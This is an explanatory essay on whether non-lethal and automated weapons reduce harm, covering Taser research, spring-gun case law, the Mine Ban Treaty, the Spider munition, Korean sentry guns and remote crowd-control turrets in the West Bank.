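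A newer study finds an effect on deaths by looking at rulings in which American appeals courts limited when police may use a Taser. NIJ, the research agency of the US Justice Department, describes a 2010 ruling that an unarmed man's refusal to release his arms for handcuffing did not justify a shock. In 2016 the appeals court for five eastern states ruled against using the Taser's pain simply to control someone. Insurance Journal's *How Civil Immunity Lawsuit Led to Limits on Taser Use* (2017) reports that the manufacturer predicted the 2016 ruling could lead to more fatal shootings, though the manufacturer had a commercial interest in saying so.

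Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck tested whether Tasers replace lethal force in *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024). They compared regions where the courts had changed their position on Tasers with regions where they had not, and found that the changes were associated with more fatal police shootings. According to the summary *Appeals Court Rulings on Tasers Linked to More Fatal Police Shootings*, shootings rose where the courts became stricter. If stricter rulings caused the increase, Tasers had been preventing some shootings.

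However, these rulings mostly protect people who pose little danger, whom police are already forbidden to shoot. The rulings could cause shootings only if officers also became wary of using the Taser in dangerous cases, or if small struggles grew into dangerous ones. Both are possible, but the United States has only about a dozen regional appeals courts, so a few coincidences in timing could also produce such a pattern.

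In *Revenge Effects and Electronic Control Weapons*, Vaughn, Greene and Klinger (2023) present evidence that Tasers can instead lead to shootings, arguing that in numerous cases officers would have held fire if no Taser had been present. For example, an officer with a Taser might move closer to someone holding a knife and, if the Taser fails, be too close to retreat.

Individual cases are hard to interpret, however. In September 2024, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas police have option to use ‘less-lethal’ force*, officers used a Taser on a man who charged at them with a metal bat. It didn't stop him, and while they tried again, another officer shot him dead. Without the Taser, they might have shot him sooner or kept their distance. Researchers can collect cases in which a Taser failed before a shooting, but they have no matching record of the shootings that Tasers prevented,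 so these cases can't show the net effect of Tasers on shootings.

Rigorous studies of the question are rare. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, screened 4,510 records on American reforms meant to reduce police force or complaints. They found 18 studies good enough to include, ten of them about body cameras. Only one tested adding or banning a weapon such as the Taser. On present evidence, Tasers probably prevent some shootings and contribute to others, and nobody has shown convincingly which they do more often.

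### Soldiers at checkpoints and the Pentagon's reviews

American soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan faced a choice like the police officer's, but at longer range. A car that did not slow down might carry a bomb, or a family that had misread a hand signal. Besides rifles, troops had ways to warn the driver, including laser dazzlers, which cause glare but are not meant to blind. *Less Lethal Capabilities in the Escalation of Force* (Swenson, 2009), a presentation from the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons office, lists pen flares and nets for stopping vehicles among the equipment in use.

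A warning device can prevent a shooting by giving the soldier information, which a Taser usually can't do. A driver who brakes when a green light hits the windscreen is probably not a bomber. Speeding up is weaker evidence that the driver is one, since an innocent driver may panic and do the same. To find out how many lives such devices saved, one would need to know how many cars approached, how many drivers the soldiers warned and how many cars they fired on, at checkpoints with and without the devices.

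The main official reviews did not count any of this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined spending, policy and testing in *Defense Management* (2009). The joint non-lethal weapons programme had spent at least $386 million since 1997 on more than 50 projects. The armed services had fielded four items from these projects, three of which were variations on existing weapons or ammunition for those weapons. The latest prototype of the Active Denial System, the heat beam with the low injury rate, weighed nine tons.

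The auditors also found that troops lacked clear guidance for situations where they couldn't tell whether someone was hostile, as with most drivers at a checkpoint. Many weapons had reached the field under urgent procedures that shortened the normal tests, and commanders could not accurately predict how the weapons would affect people. A soldier who doesn't know whether a non-lethal weapon will stop a driver has a reason to rely on a rifle instead.

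The non-lethal weapons office later asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how to measure whether its weapons were useful. Romita Grocholski, Savitz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Effectively Assess the Impact of Non-Lethal Weapons*, linked what the weapons do, such as slowing a vehicle, to direct results and then to the Pentagon's strategic goals. One direct result is "gained time before deciding to take lethal action". They proposed 97 measures for these links and tried them out on 13 invented scenarios, including a small boat approaching a destroyer near Gibraltar.

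This work describes a way to collect evidence but contains very little evidence about shootings. The researchers judged the strength of the links after reading documents and interviewing people who develop, fund or use the weapons. They left the immediate tactical effects to the people who test the weapons, and recommended that the armed services start gathering data for the measures.

The 36 interviews do reveal a problem that the police trials could not. Romita Grocholski and colleagues report that troops often see non-lethal weapons as such a burden that they leave them behind, so they can't use them in place of a rifle. Some users doubt that the weapons will work. Commanders who don't know the weapons set aside little time for training, so their units stay unfamiliar with them.

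The officers in London and Chicago, like those in the Las Vegas exercise, were face to face with the suspect, so their choices don't show whether an operator at a screen would use milder force than a guard at the fence. A remote operator is in no personal danger, and so has less reason to shoot early and more time to try a warning. But the operator also sees less, and may find it easier to fire at a figure on a screen. Researchers could adapt the Las Vegas exercise to test this by showing guards the same scenes in person and through a turret's camera, giving both groups a gun and a launcher, and counting how often each group chooses each weapon.

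### A machine in the officer's place

Applying these results to an automated turret requires inference, because people made every choice in the studies. In Ba and Grogger's model, the officer's choice depends on time, danger and the fear of punishment. A turret has none of these concerns. It can repeat a warning all night, so "lazy cop syndrome" should disappear, as long as someone has written a rule requiring it to keep warning.

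Automating the weapon also removes an officer's reluctance to fire. Northamptonshire Police's *Taser Framework* (2025) records 748 incidents involving Tasers in one English county over a year. Officers fired in only 50 of them, but put the weapon's red aiming dot on someone 412 times. A turret could also point a light at an intruder before firing, but it would need a way to recognise that the person had understood and was giving up. An officer can often tell this from a face or a few words.

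Without such a check, the number of uses depends mainly on how many people pass the sensors and how often the software is wrong. Suppose 10,000 people a year walk near the fence, and the software mistakes 2% of them for intruders. A turret that fires its launcher at each of them hits 200 people a year by mistake, most of whom a tired guard might have ignored. At the invented launcher's rate of one death per 300 hits, the turret kills about two people every three years.

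Changing the turret's behaviour would be quicker than retraining a police department. Chicago needed new training material and a round of recertification before Taser use halved. A commander could raise or lower the firing threshold on every turret that shares the setting at once, and one who believes the launcher is harmless may see little reason not to lower it.

The London result might apply in part to automated turrets. A turret doesn't get angry, but people may still react to the sight of it. If its software treats a thrown stone or a sudden run as grounds for stronger force, it could reproduce the escalation that Ariel and his colleagues describe.

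Police officers and automated turrets may differ most in what they can do when a non-lethal weapon fails. The officers in Las Vegas had almost no time to react because a man with a bat was running at them. A turret is replaceable, so unless the intruder is about to reach someone, it can wait, warn again or call a guard. A rule that moves from gas to gunfire whenever the gas has no effect would lose that advantage, and would shoot a shepherd who kept walking because the wind had blown the gas away.

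## From landmines to the Spider munition

The oldest automated response system is a trap that fires at whoever touches it. A spring gun, for example, is a loaded firearm with a wire running from its trigger to a door or across a path. It acts as soon as it detects someone, so it can't wait, warn the intruder again or call a guard. Landowners set spring guns against trespassers and thieves long before software could classify targets, and judges had to decide early on what an unattended weapon may lawfully do to a person.

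In 1820 an English court ruled that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not claim compensation after setting one off by stepping on a wire. According to the California Supreme Court's *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the ruling caused such a protest that Parliament overturned it seven years later. The new law made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to cause serious injury, except inside a house at night.

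### Spring guns in American law

The best-known American case is *Katko v. Briney*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in 1971. According to the court's opinion, Edward and Bertha Briney's empty farmhouse had been broken into repeatedly over ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to an iron bed there and wired its trigger to the bedroom doorknob. They posted no warning about the gun. Edward first aimed it at the height of an intruder's stomach, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant looking for old bottles and fruit jars to steal, opened the door. The shot blew away much of his lower leg and left it permanently deformed. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensatory damages and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict.

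Bertha Briney's suggestion may have saved Katko's life, but it did not help the couple in court. The rule treats great bodily injury the same as death, and an owner may not inflict either just to protect property. An owner also may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. The trial judge allowed exceptions only for the gravest cases, such as when an intruder was committing a violent felony or endangering someone's life, which was unlikely in an empty house.

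One judge dissented, partly because nobody had asked the jury whether the Brineys meant to shoot anyone. Both had said they only wanted to scare intruders away. All the human judgment behind a spring gun comes before the intruder arrives, so it seems fair to ask what that judgment was. But Edward Briney did not explain why he had used a loaded shell.

*People v. Ceballos*, a criminal case, arose after Don Ceballos found pry marks on his garage in 1970 and wired a pistol to the doors. Two days later an unarmed 16-year-old boy forced the lock, pulled a door open and was shot in the face. Ceballos argued that because he could lawfully have shot a burglar himself, he could set a pistol to do it. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction for assault. It held that he would have had no right to shoot, because the break-in threatened nobody's life. It also refused to let guilt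 depend on whether the person who happened to open the door was a murderer or a boy. The judges reasoned that someone standing in the garage might have seen that he didn't need to shoot, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". They also worried about the danger to children, firemen and police officers. In one of the cases the Iowa judges had collected, a spring gun killed a policeman when he opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop.

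The textbook chapter *Spring Guns* sets out the argument of those who have defended spring guns: that the gun is merely the resident's agent, and that it may protect an elderly or infirm person who could not safely confront a burglar. An army with too few soldiers to guard a long border can make much the same argument for mines.

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, deals with the problem by limiting the device's effect. Section 3.06(5) lets people protect property with a device only if it is not designed to cause death or serious bodily injury, and if they know of no substantial risk that it will. Using the device must also be reasonable in the circumstances, and unless it is of a customary kind, its owner must take reasonable care to warn likely intruders. These rules would usually allow a spiked fence and would forbid the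 Brineys' shotgun. The Tennessee Code's *Use of device to protect property* has nearly the same wording on death and serious harm. The official Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §703-306* explains that some protective devices are allowed to cause discomfort or injury, within strict limits.

Under such rules, legislators decide in advance the worst effect allowed, because nobody will be there to judge the intruder. Iowa's legislature later applied the same idea directly to traps. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a trap for people that can cause serious injury, even if the trap never goes off.

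This body of law covers householders and shopkeepers but does not bind soldiers in a war. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) revisits *Katko* with commercial guard robots in mind. An unattended tear gas launcher would be a difficult case under the Model Penal Code because of the injuries its canisters can cause. The Code's test also depends partly on what the owner knows, so it could favour an owner who has never looked at the injury figures.

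### The Mine Ban Treaty

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans anti-personnel mines. The text, which the UN's mine action service UNMAS publishes, forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them under any circumstances. It defines an anti-personnel mine as a mine that is designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact and that will "incapacitate, injure or kill" one or more people.

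Because the ban covers mines that "incapacitate", a mine with a charge so small that it only stunned people for a minute would still be banned. The ban depends on who sets off the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts mines with most other weapons, which someone has to aim and fire. The victim sets off a mine by stepping on it or catching a tripwire.

A far deadlier weapon can be lawful under the treaty if a soldier sets it off. The Claymore, for instance, is an explosive charge that throws hundreds of steel balls in one direction. The military technology site C4ISRNET notes that the treaty does not cover Claymores that someone triggers deliberately. If a soldier instead connects one to a tripwire and walks away, it becomes an anti-personnel mine.

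The Model Penal Code therefore limits how badly a device hurts each person, while the treaty tries to reduce the number of people hurt by mistake. An unattended device may be lawful under the Code if it is mild enough. The treaty sets no limit on how lethal an explosive can be, as long as a person fires it. A smaller charge would do little to prevent accidental injuries, because a shepherd would be just as likely to step on the device.

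Those mistakes are the main reason for the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Civilians were at least 84% of them, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The figures also cover other explosives left over from war, so they overstate the toll of mines alone.

The treaty does not cover some automated weapons. According to Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*, a mine is a munition placed on, under or near the ground or another surface, and mines meant for vehicles are not anti-personnel mines. A tripwire that opened a valve and released pepper spray would probably fall outside the ban because nothing explodes. A sentry gun that uses a camera to detect a person and then fires bullets would probably fall outside it too, although it also responds to the victim's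 presence.

### Spider and the removal of its autonomous mode

The United States never joined the treaty and instead focused its policy on how long a mine stays dangerous. In 2004 President George W. Bush's administration told the Pentagon that after 2010 it could no longer use persistent mines, which can remain live for decades, and called for alternatives that would destroy or deactivate themselves. The Army's replacement for persistent anti-personnel mines was Spider, a field of small grenade launchers linked by radio to an operator.

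A Spider field has up to 63 munition control units with six launchers each, or up to 378 launchers. When someone catches a tripwire, the unit sends an alert to a control station up to four kilometres away. The operator may consult a soldier who can see the ground from an observation post, and can then fire one munition, several at once or none. Adapters let the units set off other munitions, including Claymores and the Modular Crowd Control Munition, which looks like a Claymore but throws rubber balls.

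Originally the operator did not have to make that decision each time. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) published yearly reports on the weapon. According to its report for 2006, *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, the operator could either keep "man-in-the-loop" control or direct the munitions to act autonomously against intruders. The report for 2007 describes the same option but adds "if authorized", which suggests that the operator would have needed a superior's permission.

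By 2009 the Army had removed the autonomous mode, and every shot required a person. DOT&E gave no reason for the change. The 2004 policy cannot explain it, because that policy concerned mines that stay live too long, and DOT&E had said Spider met the policy's requirements while it still had the autonomous mode. Political pressure may have contributed. According to C4ISRNET, the programme met early opposition because Spider resembled a mine, and the Army later cited human control to argue that it was not one. A US Army product manager told the defence writer Scott Gourley that "a person in the loop has to actually press the button to detonate it" (*US Army tests Spider 1A (video)*, 2016).

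In 2009 the testers wrote that removing the mode reduced a unit's ability to control and fight with its munition field, as did the complexity of the equipment. The Army had already started a two-year programme in fiscal year 2008 to make up for its loss.

An army might want an autonomous mode partly because of jamming. The 2007 tests showed that jamming affected a unit's control of the field, and the testers asked the Army to check Spider against its own jammers, which American troops used to block the signals that set off roadside bombs. If the radio link fails under human control, the operator can't fire at anyone, so a shepherd in the field is safe but an attacker may get through. Munitions in autonomous mode could have kept firing at both.

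### What the tests found

Soldiers first used Spider in war before it had passed its tests. Between February and May 2009, the Army sent 66 partial systems, with fewer munitions than usual, to three brigades for the war in Afghanistan. That year, DOT&E found that the equipment was still hard to use and keep running.

In a later, larger test at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, in May 2010, soldiers achieved lethal effects against simulated attackers in 15 of 16 missions. But only 9 of 30 control units met the requirement that they be reusable up to seven times before repair. Each unit also had a safety feature that permanently disabled it if someone tampered with it, and 22 of 43 new units disabled themselves without any tampering. DOT&E blamed the complexity of the software and safety features. A platoon running a field of just 20 units for 60 hours might need 86 disposable batteries, at a cost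 of $2,400.

These failures affect the choice of effect because an operator can only fire what is loaded and working at the right place. The soldiers who lay the field make part of that choice beforehand, when they decide which positions get grenades and which get rubber balls. Chance also plays a part. If an intruder is standing in front of a crowd-control munition whose control unit has shut down, the operator may have only a grenade left to fire, or nothing.

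DOT&E tied Spider's effectiveness to good communication between operator and observer, clear rules of engagement and training. The operator depends on other people for all three. A tripwire alert shows that something moved, but not whether it was a soldier, a child or a goat, so the operator needs the observer's description before choosing between rubber balls and a grenade. An attacker may be a minute from the base, so if the description is slow or vague, the operator has to guess.

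In its 2011 report, DOT&E attributed the previous year's reliability failures to the system's complexity and the programme office's ineffective training. It also warned that soldiers lose their Spider skills without regular practice. An operator who has mostly practised with grenades will probably use them under pressure.

In June 2011, an engineer platoon at Fort Bliss, Texas, tried out tactics for the non-lethal munitions and used the munitions successfully, according to the testers. In the following year's report, DOT&E concluded that units could use lethal and non-lethal munitions to escalate force as they wished. The Army also promoted this range of responses. In the *Spider* entry in its 2012 weapons handbook, a remote soldier watches the sensors and can respond with anything from non-lethal to lethal force.

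The published results don't show whether operators choose well between lethal and non-lethal effects. DOT&E reported that soldiers could kill simulated attackers and could set off non-lethal munitions, but its yearly reports contain no count of operators who picked the wrong one. An exercise like the one with the Las Vegas police could provide that count, especially if some runs included a jammed radio link or a dead control unit, as happened in the real tests.

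The Army eventually fixed Spider's main defects, which were in reliability and reuse, and DOT&E judged the basic version suitable for use in the field after a third follow-on test in late 2012. Army modelling, which assumed lethal munitions, put casualties at 30% under the conditions the Army had set for the weapon. This is not a death rate, because military casualty figures normally include the wounded.

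The next version, Increment 1A, added digital maps and a new control unit from Northrop Grumman, and it kept the person in the loop. C4ISRNET, which covered the tests, pointed out that a field needing a trained soldier to watch it takes much more labour than one that fires by itself.

### Changes in landmine policy since 2020

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed from president to president. In 2020 the White House announced that President Trump had cancelled the Obama administration's ban on using them outside the Korean Peninsula. Under the new policy, combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region such as Europe or the Pacific, could use self-destructing or self-deactivating mines anywhere. The Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* criticised the decision as a danger to civilians and American troops.

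President Biden reversed that policy in June 2022. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the military would no longer develop, produce or export anti-personnel mines and would again limit their use to Korea. The administration made an exception in late 2024 and agreed to send such mines to Ukraine.

Trump has since cancelled Biden's policy. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an interim replacement and ordered a review, with a recommendation due within 90 days. The interim rules, which the Department of War (2025) set out in a memo, have no general geographic limit. Combatant commanders can authorise mines in major contingencies "or other exceptional circumstances", and need only inform the secretary afterwards. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it.

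A 30-day limit greatly reduces the danger to a farmer who returns after the war, but does little to protect a shepherd who crosses the field in the second week. The officer who approves the minefield accepts the risk of killing the shepherd without knowing about him, whereas a Spider operator would have received an alert and had a chance to hold fire.

Five European countries close to Russia have left the Mine Ban Treaty, all giving Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, with Finland and Poland to follow early in 2026. Poland's withdrawal, the last, took effect on 20 February. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines heavily in the war. Ukraine, still a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members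 rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict.

The treaty still has 162 members, but a monitoring group warned in CTV News' *Landmine ban treaty facing ‘greatest test’* (2026) that the withdrawals are its hardest test so far. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again, according to Abramson. As members, these countries could already use Claymores or a system like Spider with a soldier at the controls. Leaving gave them the right to use weapons that nobody has to watch. A likely military motive is to use fewer soldiers. In his memo, Hegseth praises mines for slowing an enemy "with reduced manpower requirements".

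### Plans for new minefields

The autonomous mode does not appear to have returned to Spider, and the US Army has announced no successor that would fire at people without an operator. Automation has instead advanced in mine-laying. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) describes trials in Michigan in May 2026 of a driverless version of Volcano, a truck-mounted dispenser that can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. Soldiers first fired it by remote control, and it later laid two minefields without human help. The software controlled where the mines went but had no part in selecting targets.

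Hegseth's interim policy allows the armed services to buy area denial systems that can be "remotely activated" when a threat appears and switched off when it passes. This could describe Spider, where an operator fires each munition, or a field that, once switched on by an operator, fires at anyone who enters until someone switches it off. The memo does not require a person to approve each shot, so American landmine policy would no longer prevent the Army from building the automatic firing mode it removed from Spider before 2009.

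An engineer could also have tripwires set off the rubber balls while an operator controlled the grenades. A rule like the Model Penal Code's would permit the tripwires only if the balls carried no substantial risk of serious injury, which is doubtful because rubber bullets have blinded many people. The Mine Ban Treaty would probably forbid its members to use such a field anyway, because the intruder's step would set off an explosive that injures people.

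## Sentry guns in Korea and crowd-control turrets in the West Bank

A sentry gun is a turret that uses cameras to find and track people and aims a weapon at them. Unlike a landmine, which goes off under whoever steps on it, a sentry gun can detect someone approaching from a kilometre away, order them to stop and track whether they do. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) identified only three models, two from South Korea and one from Israel.

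The South Korean companies built their sentry guns mainly around machine guns, and one company's customers asked for safeguards against mistakes. In 2022 the Israeli army installed a newer kind of turret at two places in the West Bank, with a soldier at the controls and tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets as ammunition. Requiring a person's approval mainly affects how often a gun fires at the wrong target, while the choice of ammunition largely determines how badly each shot hurts someone.

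### The SGR-A1 and the dispute over automatic fire

The South Korean government began funding the SGR-A1 in 2003, a robot meant to take over guard duty from soldiers along the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about 250 kilometres long that separates the two Koreas. Samsung Techwin, a defence subsidiary of Samsung, and Korea University had prototypes by 2006.

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes the SGR-A1 as having three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can detect an intruder about three kilometres away by day and half that distance at night. The gun can give a spoken warning and recognise when someone drops a weapon and raises both hands. Some descriptions add that it prompts for an access code, which would let a South Korean patrol identify itself. If the intruder does not surrender, the SGR-A1 can fire a light machine gun at a range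 of up to 800 metres.

Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy, so a lost shepherd would be a target until he surrendered. Velez-Green defends this for borders like Korea's, arguing that the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and that most refugees from the North have to go around it through China. But according to StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), the sensors could not reliably detect refugees, among others, during a year-long trial. A refugee who ran for the southern side without stopping to raise his hands would look much like an attacker.

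Samsung also offered milder effects. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* quotes sales literature for the gun, which it calls the SGR-1. Buyers could have a machine gun with real or rubber bullets, or an acoustic device with a tone strong enough to nauseate intruders and make them drop to the ground. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* describes the rubber bullets as a warning, although rubber bullets have blinded and killed people. Samsung wrote that "the lethal or non-lethal weapon is installed for various missions", so whoever equipped the gun for a mission chose its effect.

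Since 2007, people have disagreed about whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a command from a person. Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said that year that a human should make the final decision about shooting. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make that decision itself. He also cites a study for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news outlets as evidence that the robot has an automatic mode. Samsung denied that it has one. In 2007 the company insisted that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire" at what they detect.

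Yoo's remark is weak evidence, because an engineer could say the same about a gun built to wait for a human. The news outlets may also have repeated one another. Samsung's denials don't settle the matter either, since, as Velez-Green points out, neither the company nor South Korea could easily have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad press about killer robots on the border. Human Rights Watch (2012) is stronger evidence, because the group campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no reason to understate what the gun could do. It called the gun a precursor to an autonomous weapon and described it as firing "if a human grants the command".

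SIPRI also reports that the gun can only alert an operator, who speaks to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment and then decides whether to shoot. Each gun reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

The two versions would probably have nearly the same hardware. A gun that already finds, follows and aims at a person needs only an electrical signal to fire, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether its software can send that signal. The dispute may therefore be about a setting, which Samsung or the army could have changed between tests.

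Accounts of where the army used the gun also conflict. According to StrategyPage, South Korea halted its plan to replace guards along parts of the DMZ in 2008, after the sensors proved neither sensitive nor reliable enough in the trial. Velez-Green mentions a 2010 test in the DMZ and reports of several working units. According to SIPRI, the army never fielded the gun there, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone, but tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq. Some of the confusion may come from reporters who use "DMZ" for the whole border area, including the fences outside the zone. By 2017 the SGR-A1 was out of service.

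### The Super aEgis II and its password

DODAAM, another South Korean company, finished the Super aEgis II in 2010. The gun can detect a person three kilometres away by day and 2.2 at night. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists three weapons for it, all of them lethal: a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun, a 40 mm grenade launcher and a portable anti-aircraft missile.

Most public information about the gun's controls comes from a 2015 BBC report by Simon Parkin, which SIPRI also relies on, and much of it is the manufacturer's own account. DODAAM originally designed the gun to carry out every step by itself. It could detect people, question and warn them through a speech system, and then fire without human approval. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards.

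According to SIPRI, sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, and can't distinguish a civilian from a soldier. The Super aEgis II can reportedly also detect explosives under someone's clothes, and DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by their uniforms. Neither feature would help much in identifying a civilian, such as a shepherd, who has no explosives or uniform.

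DODAAM responded by giving the gun three modes. With a human "in the loop", an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command to shoot. With a human "on the loop", the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it fires unsupervised. DODAAM told Parkin that all of its customers used the mode with the password.

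The password and the firing command guard against different errors. The password restricts who can fire the gun, so a visitor or a soldier who bumps the console can't set it off. The firing command makes someone look at the particular person on the screen. If a crew enters the password at the start of every shift to save time, the firing command is the only safeguard left, and it depends on the operator's view and judgment.

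The spoken warning gives the person outside a chance to affect the outcome if he hears it, understands it and can safely obey it. DODAAM has reportedly sold the gun to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use it to protect air bases and other important sites. Both countries have large foreign workforces, and a labourer who wandered up to such a base might not speak the language of the warning. An operator could notice his confusion and wait, which would be impossible if the gun fired on a timer.

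These safeguards affect whether the gun fires, but not what happens to the person it hits. Armies use 12.7 mm ammunition against vehicles as well as people, and anyone it hits is likely to die. The customers could also have asked for a less lethal weapon, but DODAAM's account mentions only their concern about mistakes.

The guns' automatic modes also remain available, so an owner who has decided against using them can change his mind. The US Army removed the autonomous mode from Spider, but DODAAM kept the equivalent in the menu. Velez-Green gives the military argument for using it. An operator in charge of several guns may lose track when attackers come in waves or at several points at once, and the second it takes to approve a shot may let a sniper escape. He thinks a gun on a closed border should be able to fire on its own under supervision, and that such guns would make war less likely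 by making an attack harder to win.

Velez-Green also concedes the main weakness of supervision, that the operator would probably not foresee a wrongful shot and could only prevent later ones. He therefore wants armies to use this mode only where civilians don't go. SIPRI describes a legal debate about the same condition. Some lawyers hold that a gun unable to recognise civilians can never lawfully fire by itself. Others would allow it where there is good reason to expect no civilians and the use of force would be proportionate, and their usual example is the DMZ.

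It is unclear how many of these guns are now in Korea. SIPRI names only the two Gulf states as foreign buyers and says South Korea has never deployed the gun in the DMZ. StrategyPage (2020) says the South Korean army bought most of them for use there, usually on concrete towers with one operator for several guns. But StrategyPage also dates the gun's introduction to 2015, five years later than SIPRI does, which is a reason for some caution about its account.

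Its report followed a 2020 border shooting in which South Korean soldiers tried to use a remote-controlled 12.7 mm machine gun but could not because of a "system problem". Little seems to have become public about either Korean gun since.

### The turrets at Hebron and the Aroub camp

In Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank, Israeli soldiers guard settlers who live among a much larger Palestinian population. The army mounted a remote-controlled turret over a roadblock on Shuhada Street, where demonstrators and soldiers had often clashed, according to *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a Haaretz report reprinted by AURDIP. Many settlers live on that street, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (26 September 2022). In mid-November, McNeil's *Israel deploys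 remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) described a second site, with two turrets on a guard tower above the crowded Aroub refugee camp.

The Israeli company Smart Shooter built the turrets. Its chief executive, Michal Mor, told McNeil that a person always selects the target and the munition. The operator sits inside a guard tower, picks someone out of a crowd on a screen and can lock the turret onto a particular part of that person's body. The software uses AI to recognise and follow targets, keeps the aim steady and fires only after accounting for distance, velocity and wind speed. The turret is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because it does not select its own targets.

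The army presented the turrets as a way to reduce harm to both sides. It ruled out live ammunition, and said that soldiers who fire from a distance face less danger and are easier to supervise. It also said that precise aiming lets soldiers hit "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid bystanders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who studies autonomous weapons, told McNeil that such systems might reduce violence because they have no emotions and aim better than people.

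The argument from accuracy is plausible for sponge-tipped bullets, since a turret that holds its aim on a thigh should do less damage than a frightened soldier firing in a hurry. These rounds can still injure people badly, and Dror Sadot of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem said they can kill. The turret could presumably also hold its aim on a head, so the benefit depends on the operator and the orders.

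Accuracy matters much less with tear gas. Even if the operator carefully picks out the person throwing stones, the gas spreads to everyone nearby, including people who have stayed indoors to avoid the trouble. Residents of Aroub told McNeil that the turrets had repeatedly filled the hillside camp with gas. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," said Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper there.

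Residents also said that the machines fire without warning. Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, called the turret "even faster than the soldiers". The Korean guns can give an intruder a spoken warning before they fire, even though their users presume he is an enemy soldier. A recorded warning would be easy to add to a crowd-control turret and would give bystanders a moment to leave. The army's replies to reporters covered safety, accuracy and supervision, but not the complaint about warnings.

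Abu Hishesh described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the turret fired gas up and down the hill. On those nights the turret added to the soldiers' force and did not keep them out of danger. It may have replaced soldiers at other times, and even a small effect could matter. By the time of McNeil's report, more than 130 Palestinians had died in West Bank violence in 2022, and Palestinian attacks had killed 19 people in Israel that spring and at least 10 more Israelis later. If the turrets prevented a few confrontations that would have ended in live fire, they probably saved lives. But a soldier who can fire gas by pressing a button inside a tower may also fire it more often, as City of London officers used force more often when they carried Tasers.

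Judging between these possibilities would require knowing how many gas, sponge and live rounds soldiers fired at each site before and after the army installed the turrets, and how many people each kind of round injured. The army does not appear to have published any of this. It called the turrets a pilot and declined to tell McNeil whether it would install more elsewhere in the West Bank. Public reports do not make clear whether it later ended the pilot or made the turrets permanent.

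Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, objected to the test. He told Haaretz that the turret hung over a street used by hundreds of people, so any failure could affect many of them, and he felt that Israel's arms industry was using Palestinians for experiments. Residents also feared that someone might hack or misuse the weapon and that nobody would be held accountable. The people under the turret had no say in the trial, and without published results they can't learn much from it, though the army could argue that it has to test a crowd-control weapon in real conditions at some point.

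### Why the rules for policing are stricter

The guns in Korea are meant for combat and the turrets in the West Bank for crowd control, so different rules apply to them. In combat, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter without first trying to arrest him, unless the fighter is surrendering or can no longer fight. Police may use only the least force that the situation requires. Dispersing stone-throwers is generally policing even when soldiers do it, and the army described its turrets as a means for "approved measures of crowd dispersal". Combat and policing can be hard to tell apart when soldiers enter a camp at night to arrest armed militants and meet both stones and gunfire.

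Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, examined remote and autonomous weapons in policing in a 2014 report to the General Assembly. He welcomed less-lethal weapons in general because they can give police an alternative to firearms. But he warned that police might rely on the "less-lethal" label and stop asking whether they were using more force than necessary. Using a weapon that is unlikely to kill still breaks the rule against unnecessary force if a milder measure would have worked. At Aroub, the army would therefore have to show that it needed to gas a hillside of homes to stop the people in the street, even if tear gas is safer than bullets.

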